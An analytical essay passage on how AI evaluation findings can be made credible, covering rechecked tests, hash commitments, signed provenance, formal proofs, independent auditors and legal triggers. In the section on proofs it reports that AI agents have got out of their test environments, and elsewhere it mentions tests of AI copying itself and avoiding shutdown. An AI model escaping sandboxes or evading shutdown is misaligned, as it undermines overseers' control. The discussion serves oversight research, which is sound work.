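Several of the bodies that withstood attacks on their credibility had evidence that opponents could re-examine, or a law that required a decision by a fixed date. AI verification could have both. Some remedies reduce the number of people a sceptic has to trust, and others move the decision to people who can examine the evidence themselves, but none removes the need for trust completely. Each protects only some steps in verification. Proof that a document is genuine, for example, won't help an evaluator whose funding looks suspicious.

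### Evidence that others can recheck

The early links, in which a developer makes a claim and an outsider gets evidence about it, are easiest to attack when only one party holds the evidence. The simplest protection is for the evaluator to publish the model's version, the prompts, the number of runs and the scoring rules, so that even a hostile laboratory can repeat the test. Because models answer partly at random, a second laboratory should expect a similar but not identical result. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 30 of 100 runs, another 100 runs should produce between 17 and 43 such answers about 95% of the time. Publishing this range in advance makes it harder for a critic to present a result of 24 as a refutation.

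Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but they also want to protect audit criteria from gaming. These aims conflict because a developer can train a model on a published test. A cryptographic hash can reconcile them. It turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The evaluator publishes the test's fingerprint before the evaluation and the test itself afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that the evaluator didn't change the questions after seeing the answers.

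Hashes can also reveal changes to a developer's records. If each entry in a log includes the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry changes every later hash. A developer that gave its latest hash to several outsiders every day could not secretly rewrite earlier entries.

Websites already rely on public logs of this kind. Browsers depend on companies called certificate authorities to confirm that a site is genuine, and the logs record the certificates these authorities issue. In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, a large authority, had issued certificates for google.com that Google had never requested. Google's Chrome browser later stopped accepting Symantec's certificates.

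METR could use the same method for its redacted work on Anthropic by publishing a fingerprint of the full assessment. If Congress obtained that version, its members could check that nobody had softened it since. But a fingerprint can't show that a document was accurate or complete to begin with. A developer that leaves a secret training run out of its log still has a consistent log, and detecting the omission would take an outside measurement, such as its data centre's electricity use.

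Signed provenance extends the idea to photographs and recordings. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes C2PA, a leading standard supported by Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and various newsrooms. A camera that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically secured record to each picture, and editing software adds any changes to that record. A viewer can then trace the file back to the camera.

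In practice, the record is often lost before it reaches readers. At one news organisation that adopted C2PA early, the software for importing pictures deleted the records until the organisation persuaded the supplier to fix it. The publishing system still deletes them, so readers have to trust the organisation's claim that it holds the originals. Social media platforms also regularly remove the records, even though some of their owners sit on the standard's steering committee.

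A genuine picture can also mislead. Schellmann and colleagues describe a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. C2PA could confirm that a camera took the picture, but reporters still had to ask experts whether the missile was Iranian. Similarly, a signed video of a laptop screen shows what was on the screen, but somebody could have typed the model's supposed answer. A signature that the developer's own server added to each answer would be much harder to dismiss.

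Signatures could help whistleblowers too. If a developer signed its internal test reports, anyone with a leaked copy could check where it came from without having to trust the leaker. Most mail servers already sign outgoing messages, and researchers have used those signatures to confirm that leaked emails were genuine. But a developer that fears leaks has little reason to sign these reports, so a law might have to require it.

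Provenance records can also endanger the people who supply evidence, because they may reveal where someone took a picture and with which device. Some newsrooms deliberately give photographers in hostile places cameras without C2PA. Those photographers' pictures then appear unverified beside signed ones. Audiences who learn to expect a signature may become more suspicious of genuine evidence from people who had good reason to omit one.

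### What a machine-checked proof settles

A machine-checked proof depends least on its author's honesty. Somebody writes a specification, which states exactly what a program must do, and then a step-by-step proof that the program does it. A small program called a proof checker examines every step. As Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. For the same reason, a sceptic doesn't need to trust the company that produced the proof.

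Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these tests that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

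The guarantee is narrower than "proved secure" suggests. It applies to single-threaded programs that run with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. It doesn't rule out other bugs, so a library that returned the wrong answer to every query could still pass if it never crashed.

Anthropic invited outsiders to check the work. It is releasing materials that include proofs for programs that needed no changes, specifications that Claude could not prove, and some components that the proofs assume are correct. A sceptic can run the checker on the published proofs but has to trust Anthropic about any it withholds.

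Proofs can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines describe the processor and define "secure", and they would still fill about 500 pages.

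An error in those pages can make the proof worthless, because a checker can't catch a mistake in the specification, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires a non-negative result. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the checker accepts it.

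Vempaty and colleagues also measured how misleading the word "verified" can be. They reproduced a published method for generating checked code, and on one set of problems the checker accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs. Of those, 94.7% came with no stated requirement for the result, and only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separate specification. A proof without that tie isn't necessarily empty. But they also built a system that ties every proof to a specification, and 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of problems.

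*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) explains how people used to rely on reputation to judge whether a proof was worthwhile. When researchers announced that they had verified seL4, the core of an operating system, others assumed that the proof was substantial, since a trivial one would have embarrassed the researchers. Other experts then reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, so these habits no longer offer much protection. Keles wants people to state which properties have been proved and what the proof assumes, instead of calling software verified.

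Proofs about software do not yet show how a model will behave. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies huge tables of numbers, and somebody could prove that it does this correctly and never crashes. The same proof would hold whether the model explains how to make a nerve agent or refuses, because that depends on the numbers that training produced. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models are hard to handle with classical methods because they behave partly at random and communicate in ordinary language. Nobody has exactly specified "does not help criminals" either, since that would require defining help and predicting what people do with each answer.

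Proofs can, however, cover the ordinary software around a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends them for the infrastructure that developers use for training, research and deployment, partly because AI agents might exploit weaknesses in it. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have got out of their test environments, so a proof that a test environment blocks every unapproved connection would be valuable, though it would not prevent staff from approving the wrong connection.

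Most people can't read a proof or its specification. Keles finds a bug report more convincing because a person can understand and review it, whereas a proof makes a claim about every possible case. Similarly, an evaluator can show that a system is dangerous with one dangerous answer that others can reproduce, but showing that it is safe is much harder because that claim also covers every possible case.

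A newspaper or trade union that distrusts AI companies could hire its own specialist to run the proof checker and read the specification, so its readers or members wouldn't have to check the proof themselves. They would still have to trust somebody, but they could choose whom.

### Examiners whom rivals accept

When evidence needs interpretation, people have to trust an examiner, and agreement between examiners counts for much more if the audience doesn't see them as one bloc. The earlier example compared doubting five evaluators separately with suspecting that all five share a script. The five could also form several blocs, each with a separate 50% chance of being corrupt and following its own script. The table shows how far five warnings raise the legislator's belief from 10% when the evaluators are divided as evenly as possible among the blocs.

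| Separate blocs among five evaluators | Belief in the flaw after five warnings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 88% |

Two evaluators from different blocs would bring the legislator to 38%, and three more from the same two blocs would add only 3 points. A donor who wants the public to believe findings about AI should therefore prefer one evaluator with new funders and different politics to several that resemble METR. The legislator must also believe that the evaluators are independent, because the calculation depends on the legislator's beliefs about them.

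Another way to reassure opponents is to put them on the same team. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project that brought together 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics. Weeks of discussion barely changed their estimates of the risk. But they identified questions whose answers should narrow the gap, and one of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Theory had not moved the sceptics, but they expected a demonstration to change their estimates. A joint team could agree on such a test, and on which result would count against each side, before anybody knew the answer.

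Who pays an examiner also matters. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

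This is good evidence for central payment and random assignment, though the researchers changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The evidence is also about whether auditors told the truth, not whether the public believed them. These measures would be harder to apply to AI, because a reading from a chimney is easier to recheck than a judgement about a model, and because there are too few qualified evaluators to choose from at random.

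Brundage and colleagues propose several rules with a similar purpose. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, which would make it even harder to find qualified staff.

Disclosure alone may not help much and can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Publishing every tie is still better for METR than letting a critic discover one.

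Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

The PCAOB's history shows how this can go wrong. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect, which let it revise its files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board as part of a larger bill, but the measure did not survive in the Senate. A similar board for AI would need long waiting periods before its staff could join the firms it inspects, and funding that politicians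 could not easily cut off. It would not satisfy people who suspect everyone, but it could investigate narrower complaints, such as one about a shared donor.

### Action that does not wait for belief

The last link, action, can sometimes work without public belief if a law specifies in advance what must follow a finding. American nuclear power stations operate under licences that list essential safety equipment. If a listed item fails and staff can't restore it within a set time, they generally have to shut down the reactor, and nobody has to persuade the public first that it is dangerous.

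A rule for AI could also take into account that a developer may have captured some evaluators. Suppose a law requires a developer to withdraw a model if at least three of five licensed evaluators report a particular flaw. As before, a sound evaluator detects a real flaw 90% of the time and reports a flaw that doesn't exist 10% of the time. If all five are sound, 99% of flawed models will be withdrawn, along with fewer than 1% of safe ones. If the developer controls one evaluator, which always calls the model safe, 95% of flawed models will still be withdrawn. If it controls two, the figure falls to 73%.

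The rule works without anyone having to find out which evaluators are corrupt. But the calculation assumes that sound evaluators make mistakes independently, so an error in a test that all five use could defeat it. Critics of the evaluators could also worry that some are captured in the opposite direction. If two always reported a flaw, the law would wrongly withdraw 27% of safe models.

Legislators still have to believe in the scheme enough to pass it. They may find this easier before anyone has accused a particular company, because they won't yet know whom the rule will hurt. Automatic duties suit measurable findings, such as how often a model gives usable instructions for an attack. A finding that a model probably has dangerous goals rests on judgement, so a law could attach a milder duty to it, such as allowing a government inspection.

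Governments can also require audits of the AI systems they buy, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence. An official can refuse to buy an unaudited system even if voters don't believe the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors and researchers who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practice. This would help keep the second link, access, from depending entirely on a developer's goodwill.

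Confidential channels for insiders also bypass the public, but insiders must still trust whoever receives their reports. American aviation solved this by sending the reports to an agency other than the regulator. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration started a program for reporting safety problems, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year and has since received more than two million. It removes names before sharing what it learns.

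NASA can't investigate or punish anyone, which is partly why pilots trust it. An AI scheme could divide the work the same way. One office would receive reports, protect names and pass on questions, and another would demand documents from the company.

### Telling people what to trust

Some decisions will always depend on what the public believes. Advice about misinformation mostly teaches people what to reject, and warnings can also make them doubt true claims. When most of what people read is true, teaching them to accept reliable reports can do more good. If 10% of reports are false, raising acceptance of true reports by one percentage point adds as many correct judgements as lowering acceptance of false ones by nine points.

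In 2024, Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Emma Hoes tested tips for judging news on 3,919 Americans. Some read tips for spotting false news, some read tips for recognising reliable news, and others read a mixture. All three sets improved people's ability to tell true news from false by similar amounts. The tips on reliable news made people more willing to accept true stories and raised their trust in traditional media. The mixture worked best when 75% of the news was true, the most realistic of the proportions tested.

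The experiment used news stories, and nobody seems to have tested similar tips for findings about AI. Those tips should teach readers what to ask about any evaluator: who pays it, whether a rival can repeat its test, and whether it has ever published something its funders would dislike. Simply telling people to trust evaluators would be a mistake, because it would help dishonest evaluators as much as honest ones.

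Dishonest organisations can imitate most of what honest ones do to win trust, which *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* calls the symmetry problem. The International Burke Institute, for example, had research papers and a list of famous experts. The paper concludes that there is usually no reliable way to break the symmetry, and that pretending otherwise is worse than admitting it. That is too pessimistic about evidence that people can recheck, because a dishonest organisation can't make a proof checker accept an invalid proof or make a rival laboratory obtain the same false result.

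The timing of a message may matter too. The paper describes an argument by the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre that correcting a falsehood repeats it and so makes it more prominent. He recommends spreading accurate information early, without mentioning the falsehood. METR could explain its funding and its rules on staff friendships whenever it publishes a finding, instead of waiting for someone to accuse it. Schellmann and colleagues similarly suggest that news articles describe the editing and checking done before publication, since audiences often have no idea how much there is.

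The main reason to state an influence operation's reach when exposing it is accuracy, since the news stories that Hoes and colleagues tested reduced belief in true claims no less when they included similar context.

### Can these defences silence fair criticism?

All these schemes still depend on expert judgement, because somebody has to write the specification, set the threshold in the law or decide which auditors to accredit. The remedies therefore partly just move trust from one expert to another. But a doubt about a particular line of a specification or a particular donor is much easier to answer than a doubt about experts in general. Different people can also check different parts, so no single expert has to be right about everything.

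The more serious worry is that people in power will use a defence against "distrust campaigns" to silence critics. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* notes that automated filters mostly look for generic features of misinformation, so they can remove true statements that share those features and miss false ones that don't. A filter that removed Bass's post about METR might well remove Gyges's more specific criticism too.

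Removing criticism also destroys information. The paper argues that rivals need to hear a false claim to find out why it attracts people, and that a filter can at best declare the claim false. Promoting approved sources can backfire too, because people who already feel ignored may take it as proof that the system is rigged. An official "trusted evaluator" label could have this effect on readers who suspect METR of being too close to Anthropic.

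The paper's own remedy is open argument among rival intermediaries, such as newspapers, podcasts and civic groups, with AI as just one more participant. People would trust the process of argument more than any participant. This would protect critics like Gyges, and it suits a field in which experts disagree. But the paper presents no measurements showing that argument among rivals works better than filtering, and it concedes that free debate sometimes spreads errors. Open argument also does little against common-cause distrust, since believers in a plot can call any disagreement staged.

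Platforms could avoid much of the danger with a narrower rule that targets only people who run networks of fake identities, whatever opinions they post. OpenAI's ban on the Chinese accounts that posed as Americans to complain about data centres fits this rule, because real residents could still make the same complaint. But the rule has to allow anonymity, since a whistleblower who withholds a name is not pretending to be someone else.

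Evaluators also have to resist dismissing complaints because of who makes them. Some complaints will come from competitors or foreign governments, and a few of those will be correct. For example, if a complaint says that METR discloses too little about its funding, METR can publish more without finding out who complained.
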